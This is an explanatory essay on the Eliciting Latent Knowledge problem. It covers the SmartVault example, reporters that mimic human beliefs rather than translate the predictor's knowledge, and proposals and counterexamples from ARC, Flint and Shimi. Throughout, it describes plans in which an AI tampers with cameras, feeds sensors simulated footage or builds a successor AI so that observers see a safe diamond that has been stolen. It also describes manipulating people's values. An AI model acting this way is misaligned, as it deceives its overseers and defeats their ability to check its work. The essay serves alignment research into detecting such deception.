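# Eliciting latent knowledge and judging plans when sensors can be tampered with

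## Choosing a plan by what the cameras are predicted to show

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its ordinary outputs do not show. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests, posed the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case in which people train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good, and the system carries out those actions. Some actions make the footage look good by interfering with the cameras. A model that predicts such footage correctly has, in some sense, worked out that the interference will happen, and ELK is the attempt to get the model to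 report it.

### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators (moving devices such as locks and doors). The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

The central part of that system is the predictor, which takes the camera's observations so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. Many action sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still watch the predicted footage and rate it, and the designers can train another model to imitate the ratings. The planner, meaning whatever process proposes or selects the plan, then searches for the action sequence *a* that makes *U*(*v*(*a*)) as large as possible, where *v*(*a*) is the predicted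 footage and *U* is the rating.

The diamond does not appear in that expression, so plans that produce the same footage get the same rating, whether they keep the thief out, let him leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or put a picture of the room in front of the lens. The AI could choose one of the last two without any ill will, because the search returns whatever scores well, and making the footage look right may be easier than keeping the diamond safe if the thief is good enough.

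The owner could refuse to run plans that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues doubt that everyone would follow such a rule, because if searching over incomprehensible plans works very well, someone will have strong reasons to do it. They think independent sensors are worth having but do not want to depend on them. Their own proposal starts from what the predictor must have computed. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the thief has left with it. A model that did not account for the tampering would have predicted an empty pedestal, so the predictor's computation must include information about the tampering somewhere. People understand what it means for a camera not to show the room it points at, and they can ask about this without first settling what the AI is "trying" to do.

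A component called the reporter would answer such questions. In the simplest design, it is a second output attached to the predictor that shares the predictor's internal computation and turns it into plain-language answers. If the predicted footage shows a diamond but the reporter answers "No" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the rater has enough reason to reject the plan, even without knowing how the cameras would be fooled.

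### Two reporters that fit the same labels

People have to supply the reporter's training data, and they can label only the cases they understand. The obvious procedure is to collect scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see, have people answer questions about them, and train the reporter to give the same answers. The designers then hope that the reporter will keep answering truthfully in cases nobody can check. They have some reason to hope so, because the predictor has already built a model of the situation, and describing that model may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

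To show how the procedure can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume a very simple predictor that uses a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which others, with a rule for the probability of each variable given those that point to it. One node represents the plan, two others represent the earlier and later parts of the video, and the rest can represent anything from the voltage on a wire to the presence of a robber. Given the plan and the earlier video, the predictor computes the joint probability of all the other variables and uses it to predict the later video. The human labeller also has a Bayes net, but with different nodes. The labeller watches the whole video, infers the likely values of those nodes, and uses the relevant ones to answer the question.

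Here *z* is what the predictor has inferred about its own nodes, and *v*(*z*) is the footage it derives from *z*. Two quite different reporters can arise.

The direct translator uses a function *T* to compute from *z* the value each human node should have, then answers from *T*(*z*). Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, and the human has one node for where the diamond is. *T* then searches the points for the diamond and sets the human's node to "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country".

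The human simulator uses only the plan, the earlier footage and the predicted footage *v*(*z*). It works out what a person would believe after seeing them and answers according to those beliefs.

Take four plans and the question "Is the diamond in the room?" The first three are in the training data.

| Plan | What the predictor has inferred | Predicted footage | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
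|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the doors | Diamond in robber's pack | Robber takes diamond | No | No | No |
| Let the robber tape a photograph over the lens | Diamond in robber's pack | Photograph slips, pedestal empty | No | No | No |
| Corrupt the camera's memory | Diamond in robber's pack | Diamond on pedestal | None | No | Yes |

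Both reporters match every label, so training on the labels doesn't favor either one. On the fourth plan, the human simulator's answer rewards the planner for tampering, just as the footage alone did. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, which scores well by copying them, while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly.

The human simulator and the direct translator can give very different answers even when the predictor is unsure. In one of the ARC report's examples, a plan reads the same memory location over and over, which tends to corrupt neighbouring memory and eventually the camera's image. The predictor has learned this and assigns a 49% chance to tampering that makes the diamond look safe and a 1% chance to the vault actually stopping the thief, so there is about a 50% chance that the footage will show the diamond in place. A person who sees no significance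 in the memory reads would give each event a 1% chance and, after seeing a safe-looking diamond, would think the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore splits the predictor's 50% evenly between them and gives the diamond a 25% chance of being safe, while the direct translator gives it 1%.

### When the predictor's concepts do not match ours

In the vault, *T* was easy to write down because points in space can be converted into "in the room" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's nodes might have no such simple relation to human ones. The literature calls this difficulty an ontology mismatch, where a system's ontology is the set of basic things and categories it uses. A predictor might work with atoms where people work with solid objects, or forecast social events from principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues think a clean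 mismatch in basic physics is unlikely. They worry most about messy cases, in which the model's internal structure contains little that a person would recognise as a concept, and they saw signs of this in the large language models of 2021.

A mismatch can make the direct translator more complicated than the human simulator. The report's example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from the changing counts they infer objects that sit still, flicker or travel diagonally. To tell whether an object is present, the direct translator must contain the object's full pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the object. The human simulator needs only the rules by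 which people expect objects to behave, and these grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the human simulator can be both shorter and faster. A training procedure that favours short or fast programs would then favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

Christiano and colleagues could not say whether this problem made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They thought much of the rest might come from predictors that themselves learn or optimise while making a forecast.

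### The goal, and what counts as knowing

The formal statement of ELK starts from an "unaligned benchmark": a model *M*, a loss function that measures its errors, and an algorithm that adjusts *M* to reduce the loss. A solution supplies a modified model *M*⁺, which has the same inputs and outputs but can also answer a question *Q* in natural language after producing them. It also supplies a way to train *M*⁺ with a similar amount of computation. The trained *M*⁺ must then meet three conditions:

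1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as the benchmark's.
3. When someone asks it *Q*, it produces an answer *A* that it does not unambiguously "know" is worse than another answer *A*′.

The limits on cost exist because developers would have a motive to build an untruthful system if a truthful one were much more expensive. *M*⁺ can be ignorant or wrong and still meet the condition on answers. It fails only if it gives a worse answer while knowing a better one. ARC applies this test only to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer, a restriction it calls narrow elicitation.

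Everything then hangs on the word "know", for which Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition. They give a set of informal signs. Suppose the model, on some input, answers *A* instead of *A*′. The case that it knew better is strong if all of the following hold:

- *Q* is plainly about something in the real world, call it *Z* (here, where the diamond is), both on this input and in the relevant training examples.
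- *A* and *A*′ are very different answers.
- *Z* has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases. It would answer *Q* correctly where people could work out *Z* for themselves, if doing so lowered its loss.
- *Z* matters to the model's original task: the best output would be very different if *Z* were different.
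- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks *Z*, and the model achieves a lower loss because of that.
- On this very input, the same feature gives the model a much lower loss in the real world, where *A*′ is right, than it would have in a world where *A* was the better answer.

These conditions are not necessary ones, and a person still has to judge each case. Christiano and colleagues accept that for now because the failures they describe are clear-cut. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond is in the room, even though the predictor's forecast depends on the diamond being gone. But much of the list ties knowledge to prediction. The model counts as knowing where the diamond is because the diamond's location helps it predict the footage correctly.

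### Builder and breaker

ARC looks for a solution by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people label the data. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. ARC rejects the strategy unless the builder can show that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would not produce the bad reporter.

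The breaker's reply to training on easy questions is the human simulator, a reporter that answers as a human onlooker would. The builder next tries to get labels that an onlooker could not supply. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool everyone watching, and then labels the footage from inside knowledge. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. If the operator exploits one that the onlooker doesn't consider, a reporter that imitates the onlooker gets the label wrong. The breaker then proposes a reporter that still reasons in human terms, but more thoroughly than any person, and considers all hundred flaws. This reporter fits the labels as well as the direct translator does, but it misses any attack that relies on physics no human knows.

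So the builder brings in AI assistants to teach people the physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small corrections, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any method of explaining them to people would need. Assistants able to teach people the physics would then exceed the limit on computation.

Other strategies leave the labels unchanged and penalise the reporter for how it computes its answers. One of them favours reporters that rely on early steps of the predictor's computation, on the theory that the predictor must compute what happens to the diamond before it can compute the footage. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera so that nobody could notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal. The predictor can now compute what people will believe before it computes whether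 the diamond is stolen, so the strategy favours a reporter that answers with what people will believe.

These scenarios don't have to be likely, because ARC wants a worst-case guarantee, a method that works for every predictor that training could plausibly produce. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for AI of human ability may fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and little time to find another. They also think theory moves faster this way, since one can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run a single experiment. ARC concedes on its homepage that the approach may miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. This is a serious drawback, because a strategy that fails against an imaginary thief with perfect timing might still work on every system that anyone builds, and the game cannot show this.

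In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered outsiders money to play the builder. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Each prize-winning proposal had got past the counterexamples listed up to then, and ARC published a new counterexample for each main family of winners. One proposal was to penalize abrupt changes in answers. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen showing a false picture might go up in front of the lens in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of video. The direct translator gives the same answer on the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", so the penalty should distinguish them. ARC replied that a predictor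 might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting a single "not" would then barely change the predictor but would greatly change the world it describes, so the direct translator's answers would be the ones that change abruptly.

No known method meets the goal. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (October 2024), ARC wrote that it no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's newer aim, which is to understand a network's outputs better than one can by running the network on random inputs. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He adds that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

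### If the reporter told the truth

Suppose somebody succeeds anyway, and every predictor comes with a direct translator for little extra effort. Christiano and colleagues hold that asking whether the video shows what is really happening would then be enough for evaluators to avoid plans that tamper with the camera.

A truthful reporter alone does not guarantee that the chosen plan protects the diamond. The reporter passes on what the predictor has computed, in answer to the questions people think to ask. The planner now searches for plans that produce both good footage and good answers, and a powerful search may find some that nobody had in mind when choosing the questions. For instance, a plan might feed every sensor exactly what it would have shown if the vault had done nothing. The reporter's truthfulness alone doesn't determine whether the predictor would still track the diamond in that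 case, or which question would reveal the theft. If people had truthful reports of everything the predictor has computed, could they tell a plan that protects the diamond from one that fakes the footage?

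## The case that honest answers are enough

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that honest answers would be enough to judge plans, even if the reporter can answer only the clear, familiar questions of narrow elicitation. People would ask whether the footage came about in the ordinary way, which they know well, so they wouldn't have to list the ways it could be faked.

### Why the footage looks the way it does

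Suppose powerful AI systems run much of the world, and every camera shows people who look safe and seem to be living the lives they want. The natural explanation is that the AI met people's needs, they carried on as usual, and working cameras recorded them. That is one possible causal history of the footage, meaning the chain of events by which it came to look as it does. Christiano and colleagues list others that would produce the same pictures:

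- The data does not come from the camera.
- The camera's light detectors have failed.
- The camera works, but it points at a moving picture of a person.
- It points at solid, human-shaped objects, which are automata.
- It points at real people, who are actors trained to look happy.
- It points at the original people, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

Each history keeps a little more of the ordinary story than the one before, and we could add more. In all of them, the pictures look normal only because somebody did extra work. A screen in front of the lens can show anything, so it will show people going about their business only if the filmmaker took care to make it do so. A person with machine-controlled neurons could behave far more strangely than usual, and seems normal only because the operator is imitating their usual behavior.

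The overseer therefore only needs to ask why the person on camera looks like the person who was there yesterday, rather than ask a separate question about each trick. The reporter has to distinguish "it's the same person, and people change little in a day" from every other explanation. It doesn't have to describe the alternative, which might involve technology that people have no words for. Christiano and colleagues would even accept the answer that the resemblance "just happened by chance", because the overseer would then know that the ordinary explanation is false.

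In the SmartVault, the owner would ask why the pedestal looks the same this morning as it did last night. If the honest answer is anything other than that the diamond stayed put and the camera filmed it, the owner rejects the plan. A powerful planner may search through thousands of kinds of tampering that nobody has imagined, but the owner can reject them all by asking this one question. The owner can also accept a good plan without understanding it. The vault might stop the thief by a sequence of actuator movements that no engineer could follow, and the honest answer would still be that the diamond stayed put and the camera filmed it. This is the strongest part of ARC's case, although it assumes the predictor is still tracking the diamond.

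The question also still has a clear answer under an ontology mismatch. Suppose someone asks an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI may have no concept of a lasting chair, but it should still answer yes, because people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05 by saying it is the same chair. If somebody had swapped the chair for a carefully chosen lookalike at 7:05, the reporter would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That answer would be just as wrong if somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, because they would have picked the pieces to match, whether or not philosophers would call the result "the same chair".

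Asking an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate is harder, because people have no settled view on which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues do not expect a narrow reporter to settle that question. They would instead keep asking how the object came about. If an alien process assembled it, the best explanation in human terms may be that the atoms came together at random, or that something happened which people cannot understand. If somebody picked it from a strawberry plant, people can understand that explanation and ask where the plant came from. It grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and the chain eventually reaches a plant that was alive before the AI had done anything strange and that nobody doubts was a strawberry plant. Because this method traces the object back to a clear case, it does not have to draw a line through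 the unclear ones, as a classifier trained to recognise strawberries by their atoms would.

The human explanation can even be wrong. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party in the pattern people call miasma, the AI should say that miasma was present, since something real produces that pattern. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should say that miasma was not the cause, even though the overseers would have guessed otherwise. Christiano and colleagues would not count a mistake about miasma as a failure of ELK, because the human idea is too poor to support definite answers. The example still shows that a reporter can be useful without first teaching its overseers better science.

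### From one day's safety to a choice of action

*How is ARC planning to use ELK*, an online question-and-answer thread, briefly describes how honest reports might guide an AI in decisions that go beyond whether a diamond has moved. ARC hopes to train AI systems on people's ratings of how much they like the actions the systems propose. If the raters know everything the model knows, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Where the model knows more, the reporter supplies the facts that the raters lack.

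Knowing some facts would not help today's raters. To judge a plan by its effects in a thousand years, they might need to know whether some alien form of life matters morally, and they may not yet have the concepts to think about that properly. The question "How good are the consequences of this action?" is far outside the scope of narrow elicitation. Christiano and colleagues propose to leave such questions to people in the future, and to use the reporter only to make sure that those people are safe and are who they appear to be. In this approach, which they call indirect normativity, the designers specify a process for reaching conclusions about what is good, and the AI acts on those conclusions.

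In its simplest form, with a single user and no uncertainty about what each action leads to, it works like this:

1. The AI considers several possible worlds, one for each course of action open to it.
2. The user looks at possible versions of themselves about 24 hours from now, one or more in each world. They ask the reporter what happened to each one: did they eat, did anyone hurt them, are they really as they appear on camera?
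3. The user picks the version whose decisions they would trust most. Call this person *H*₁. The user may also pick somebody else, for example if they are about to die or think another person wiser.
4. *H*₁ picks the next delegate, *H*₂, from the same set of worlds. Since *H*₁ lives in the future and nobody can consult them, the AI predicts what they would say after questioning the reporter.
5. *H*₂ picks *H*₃, and so on for many rounds. The AI then predicts how much the last delegate would like each action available today, and takes the one they like best.

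Suppose a landowner's AI can either sell a field to a stranger today or keep it, and the owner has no idea what the field is worth. With only two rounds of delegation, the ratings out of ten might be as follows.

| Who rates | Whom they rate | Predicted footage | Ordinary causal history? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner today | Owner tomorrow, field sold | Rested and fed | Yes | 9 |
| Owner today | Owner tomorrow, field kept | Rested, missed breakfast | Yes | 7 |
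| Owner tomorrow, field sold | Owner next week, field sold | Cheerful, praises the buyer | No | 0 |
| Owner tomorrow, field sold | Owner next week, field kept | Has looked into the buyer and the price | Yes | 8 |

Today's owner prefers the version who got breakfast, so *H*₁ comes from the world in which the AI sells the field. *H*₁ then compares two versions from next week. One looks delighted, but the reporter reveals that the buyer has kidnapped the owner and hired an actor. *H*₁ therefore delegates to the other version, who lives in the world where the AI keeps the field and has had a week to learn about it. This delegate rates today's options, giving selling a 1 and keeping a 9, so the AI keeps the field. The breakfast affects only the choice of whom to trust. Today's owner never has to judge the sale, and the reporter answers only simple questions about food and identity.

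For safety, it matters that the person who judges a world doesn't have to live in it. It might be much easier for an AI to make future people pleased with whatever it has done than to make money for them in a competitive economy, so if each world's inhabitants graded it, the AI would have a reason to manipulate them. When a delegate from elsewhere grades the world, making its inhabitants easy to please doesn't raise the grade.

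Christiano and colleagues present this as a sketch, and they list what has to be true for it to be a reasonable goal for an AI:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complex plans to gain flexible influence and keep its options open.
- People can accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them to work out what is good. Until then it does the basics, as judged by present moral views, and doing them does not get in the way of acquiring resources.
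- The AI can reason competently about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason competently about their situation.

An honest reporter doesn't make any of these assumptions true. The argument depends most on the assumption that people can stay safe without losing influence, because that is a claim about how the world works. If people could stay safe only by giving up resources to less scrupulous competitors, a truthful reporter would describe that choice accurately, but they would still have to make it.

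Two obvious worries have fairly good answers. The first is that small mistakes at each step could add up until the last delegate is somebody the first would have hated. Christiano and colleagues call this risk essentially inevitable, since people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they have no other way to reach better judgement. The second is that no AI could predict the opinions of people many steps away. Christiano and colleagues reply that it hardly needs to, because it can keep people safe, gather influence on their behalf, and wait to hear what they want. An AI working against human interests would also have to plan for a long line of successors, each using what the last one gathered, so an equally capable AI working for humans should be able to do the same kind of reasoning.

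The sketch leaves out a good deal. Actions have uncertain results, so a delegate would really choose a probability distribution over people, and somebody has to decide how to combine their opinions. A delegate may discover that the AI cannot feed them tonight and wish it had acted differently last week. The AI also has to answer conditional questions, such as what a person would say next week if it took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether it is reasonable to ask this of the AI. They are hopeful because any system that plans far ahead must consider such questions at least implicitly.

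### Changes that no honest answer would reveal

A person looking at a version of themselves from tomorrow can see that nobody has shot them, but may not notice that somebody has talked them into a position they would never have endorsed, or infected them with a virus that will slowly change their values over several years. Christiano and colleagues call this subtle manipulation and accept that a narrow reporter will usually miss it.

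The reason is that people expect explanations for some things but not others. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Nobody expects a better explanation than chance. If tiny machines in Bob's brain nudged a neuron to produce the 7, a narrow reporter may still say "chance", because it treats the machines like any other detail of brain chemistry that people don't understand. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people expect that he knows the answer and is telling her. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the word for him, the reporter would be clearly wrong to say that he learned it at school. Honest answers can expose an impostor who gives all the right replies, but they can't distinguish random noise from a clever scheme that works through the same poorly understood details.

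One example in the ARC report is a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Every step toward that decision looks like ordinary reflection. If the AI rates outcomes by what the viewer eventually concludes, it gives a world full of paperclips the highest rating and has no reason to warn anyone about the advertisement.

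A more ambitious reporter could reveal whether something the viewer would disapprove of had influenced their decision. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the approaches in their report could produce one. They rely instead on successful manipulation being rare, because it requires somebody to select an action very carefully. Before the advertisement appears, the viewer has no strong preference among the many advertisements they might see, so the futures that follow from them all look about equally good. Suppose that in 999 of a thousand such futures the viewer later rates the paperclip world 0 out of 10, and in the remaining one they rate it 10. The average is 0.01, so the AI can reject the paperclip world without knowing how the advertisement works, or even that anybody has manipulated the viewer.

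This requires the AI to consider what could have happened and didn't. It has to compare its own possible actions anyway in order to plan, but here the marketer chose the advertisement. The AI has to work out which others the marketer might have shown and what the viewer would have concluded from each. It may know only that somebody is probably trying to influence the viewer, without being able to identify any of the options they considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that whatever rough reasoning lets the AI predict the marketer's success would also let it estimate what would have happened otherwise. They call this plausible but far from certain, and think counterfactuals could well remain an open problem even after somebody solves narrow elicitation.

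Averaging can also go wrong when there is no manipulator. Suppose people stay sane only in air of a certain composition and pressure, and in most other atmospheres they lose their judgement so slowly that no observer notices. An AI that averaged over many possible atmospheres would reject the unusual conclusions people reach in normal air and adopt those of the majority, who have gone mad. This method cannot distinguish the healthy atmosphere from the marketer's advertisement, because both are rare conditions that lead to rare opinions.

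To deal with this, Christiano and colleagues would use the average by default but let arguments override it. One such argument is that a certain condition most resembles the environment people are adapted to. Showing that a condition would have happened had nobody asked would not be enough, since an adversary may have arranged that too. This approach seems sensible, but it requires someone to judge which unusual influences on people are healthy, and the honest reporter does not supply that judgement. Christiano and colleagues class the atmosphere problem as a general difficulty of rapid technological change, which careful people could handle by changing their surroundings slowly.

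An owner who only wants to know whether a thief has taken the diamond doesn't need protection from five years of slow persuasion. That protection matters once we judge plans by people's own future opinions, as the delegation proposal does.

### Would a safe reporter have to know our values?

The argument so far depends on a reporter being able to apply human concepts correctly to situations that no human has labelled. Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, doubts that the reporter could extend those concepts very far if it learned them only from value-neutral questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. When people meet something sufficiently new, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on what they care about. Answers that leave out their values therefore do not determine how they would extend those concepts.

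Flint and colleagues, in *Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022), develop this into an argument that a safe reporter would prove too much. They define an automated ontology identifier as a procedure that takes a predictor, along with correct human answers from an "easy set" of cases, and finds a reporter for a yes-or-no question. It has to meet two guarantees:

- **Safety:** the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
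- **Generalization:** the reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

The safety guarantee rules out a reporter that gives random answers, and the generalization guarantee rules out a procedure that memorises the labelled cases and refuses everything else. The procedure has to succeed only when the predictor does "useful computation", meaning that some simple function of the predictor's intermediate values would give answers that meet both guarantees.

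Let *C* be all the cases in which the question has a definite answer, and *E*₀ the easy set. The procedure returns a reporter that outputs "yes" in a set of cases *B*₁. The safety guarantee ensures that all those answers are correct, and the generalization guarantee ensures that at least one of the cases lies outside *E*₀. The designers can add the new cases to their labelled data, which gives them a larger easy set *E*₁. They then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and run the procedure again. They keep all the reporters and answer "yes" whenever any of them does, which is safe because no reporter outputs "yes" wrongly. If they can always find another predictor that does useful computation while any case remains outside the easy set, the process can stop only when the easy set fills *C*, giving them a perfect oracle built from a limited set of easy answers.

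Flint and colleagues find it hard to believe that an oracle could learn, from data containing nothing about people's values, to answer correctly even in situations so strange that people would first have to rethink their concepts. A reporter could avoid those situations by stopping in time, but they argue that knowing when to stop also takes knowledge of values.

In the discussion under the post, they illustrate the point with a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all look healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. If a reporter is asked whether the dog is healthy, it ought to hesitate. Yet the owner wouldn't mind if the robot did the same to the diamond, and nobody minds when a dog merely turns around. A reporter can't tell from the geometry alone which changes matter.

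Flint and colleagues neither found a formal contradiction nor showed that repeating the procedure ever produces the perfect oracle. One reader showed how it might fall short. Suppose the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only essays under 100,000 characters. Each round of improvement deletes one space from the end of an essay and classifies what is left. Every round handles a few new cases, namely slightly longer essays that end in enough spaces, but the procedure can go on forever without handling an ordinary long essay. Flint's team agreed that the argument may need a stronger guarantee, such as that each round solves some percentage of the remaining cases.

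Other readers objected that repetition cannot create information. If the easy answers don't determine the hard ones, repeating the procedure won't help, and if they do, a single good inference could have reached the same result. The reply was that nobody knows how much information the easy answers contain. This seems right, so the mathematics does not settle whether human concepts extend reliably.

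A more direct reply is that a reporter may answer "ambiguous". It has to recognise the easy cases, solve some of the hard cases that have a clear answer, and decline to answer the rest. The planner then looks for plans that get a clear "yes", which steers it away from worlds where someone has taken the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembled it. Another reader pointed out that the formal argument covers only cases with a definite answer. The surprising conclusion, that the oracle would know how people revise their concepts, comes from tacitly including cases where the question's meaning is unclear. If *C* includes those cases, there is much less reason to believe the designers can always find another useful predictor.

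This reply refutes the claim that every safe reporter must become all-knowing. It doesn't resolve the case of the mirrored dog, because the reporter still has to notice that "healthy" has become doubtful. Asking what caused the dog's condition would probably help. Its organs look sound because something rebuilt them molecule by molecule, which is not the explanation any owner has in mind when they see a healthy animal after surgery. But the same question would also flag the mirrored diamond, and the owner would lose a good plan. Flint's side also raised this problem, noting that a developer who rejects every plan with strange effects may fall behind less careful competitors. How much that matters depends on how often the best plans leave the things people care about in a condition that has no ordinary explanation. Such plans should be rare when a diamond only has to stay on its pedestal.

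## The case that a truthful report can miss a theft

Honest answers about the diamond help the owner only if the predictor has computed where the diamond is. *Is ELK enough?* (Adam Shimi, 2022) describes plans for which a predictor could forecast every frame of footage correctly without computing the diamond's location. The examples, developed with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, leave no ambiguity about what counts as the diamond, and the plan contains all the information needed to work out where it ends up. Yet for some reasonable predictors, a direct translator would answer "Yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" even if a thief had left with it.

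### How a predictor can lose track of the diamond

Shimi starts with plans that take over every sensor without the takeover showing in the readings. Each sensor then receives what it would have recorded if the system had done nothing (the no-op plan). Shimi calls this "going into the matrix"; a plainer name is a simulated feed. The rest of the plan can do anything except restore the sensors.

Suppose the diamond would sit on its pedestal all night if the vault did nothing, and the predictor has to forecast the footage until morning. At 1 a.m. the plan switches the sensors to a simulated feed, and at 2 a.m. it opens the back door to a thief. A thorough predictor would now track two diamonds, a real one in the thief's bag and a simulated one on the pedestal, although only the simulated one affects the footage. A lazy predictor avoids the extra work as follows:

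1. It works out that from 1 a.m. the sensors will show what they would have shown under the no-op plan.
2. It works out that the plan never restores the sensors, so nothing that happens to the real diamond can change the footage.
3. It stops updating the real diamond's location.
4. It still has to forecast the simulated diamond, which behaves just as the real one would have under the no-op plan. It already has a variable for a diamond that behaves like that, so it reuses the variable.

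The lazy predictor makes the same forecasts as the thorough predictor with less computation. Training penalizes only errors in the predicted footage, so it gives the thorough predictor no advantage. But the lazy predictor has a single diamond variable with the value "on the pedestal", and a reporter that translates this variable into plain language will report that the diamond is in the vault.

Here are the results for five plans. One builds a successor AI, meaning a more capable one whose actions the predictor cannot foresee.

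| Plan | Real diamond by morning | Predicted footage | Lazy predictor's variables | Report from lazy predictor | Report from thorough predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | In the vault | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal; feed live | Yes | Yes |
| Lock the door | In the vault | Door locks, diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal; door locked; feed live | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated feed, then let a thief in | Stolen | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal; feed simulated | Yes | No |
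| Simulated feed, no thief | In the vault | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal; feed simulated | Yes | Yes |
| Build a successor AI | Depends on the successor | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal; successor exists; nothing about the feed | Yes | Cannot say |

With the lazy predictor, the owner hears "Yes" every time. The answer is true for the simulated feed without a thief, but only by luck, since the owner would have heard "Yes" even if the thief had come.

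Christiano and colleagues argued that a predictor must have information about tampering, because otherwise it would forecast an empty pedestal. That argument holds for the lazy predictor, which can't complete its first two steps without the information that the sensors are cut off. But it doesn't need information about the theft, because once the feed is simulated, it can predict every frame correctly whether or not anyone touched the diamond.

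The lazy predictor doesn't know about the theft, judging by the informal signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list. One sign is that a model does better at its task in the real world than it would if the other answer were true, but the lazy predictor does equally well either way. A reporter that fails to mention the theft therefore leaves out nothing the predictor knows, so someone could completely solve ELK, as its inventors define it, and the owner could still lose the diamond. This example differs from the human simulator and the other bad reporters in the ARC report, which each give an answer that the predictor's own computation contradicts.

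### Asking about the sensors instead

The predictor can stop tracking the real diamond without losing accuracy only if the simulated feed lasts. If the plan switched the cameras back on at 6 a.m., the footage would show an empty pedestal, and a predictor that had stopped tracking the diamond five hours earlier would get it wrong. The predictor must therefore have determined that the feed is simulated and will stay that way. Shimi proposes asking about this directly, with a question such as "Does the plan tamper with the sensors?"

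An honest reporter would answer "Yes" for both simulated-feed plans, and the owner would reject both. One of the plans is harmless, but the owner loses little by rejecting it, since few good ways of guarding a diamond involve tampering with every camera in the building.

Shimi is still uneasy about this repair. The owner asked a plain question about a physical object and had a perfect translator, but also had to ask how the observations relate to the object. If other plans require other such questions, the owner needs to know all of them before trusting a "Yes" about the diamond.

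### A successor that the predictor cannot follow

Shimi's attempt at such a plan is to build a successor AI that is strictly smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what this AI will do, but it can predict that the sensors will show exactly what they would have shown under the no-op plan. Shimi compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. You can predict that you will lose, even though you probably can't predict his next move.

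Someone can be sure of a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry, explains this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict every move, because it played better than they did, but they still knew that it would steer toward a win.

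Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5% chance. Now imagine a player called RandomBlue that picks every move at random, using the probabilities you would give Deep Blue's moves. You assign the same probabilities to either player's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Your belief about the result therefore contains information that your beliefs about the individual moves do not. In the same way, a predictor can predict with certainty that the footage will look normal without predicting whether the successor will guard the diamond, replace the feed or hand the diamond to a thief, so a reporter that searches the predictor's computation for the theft won't find it.

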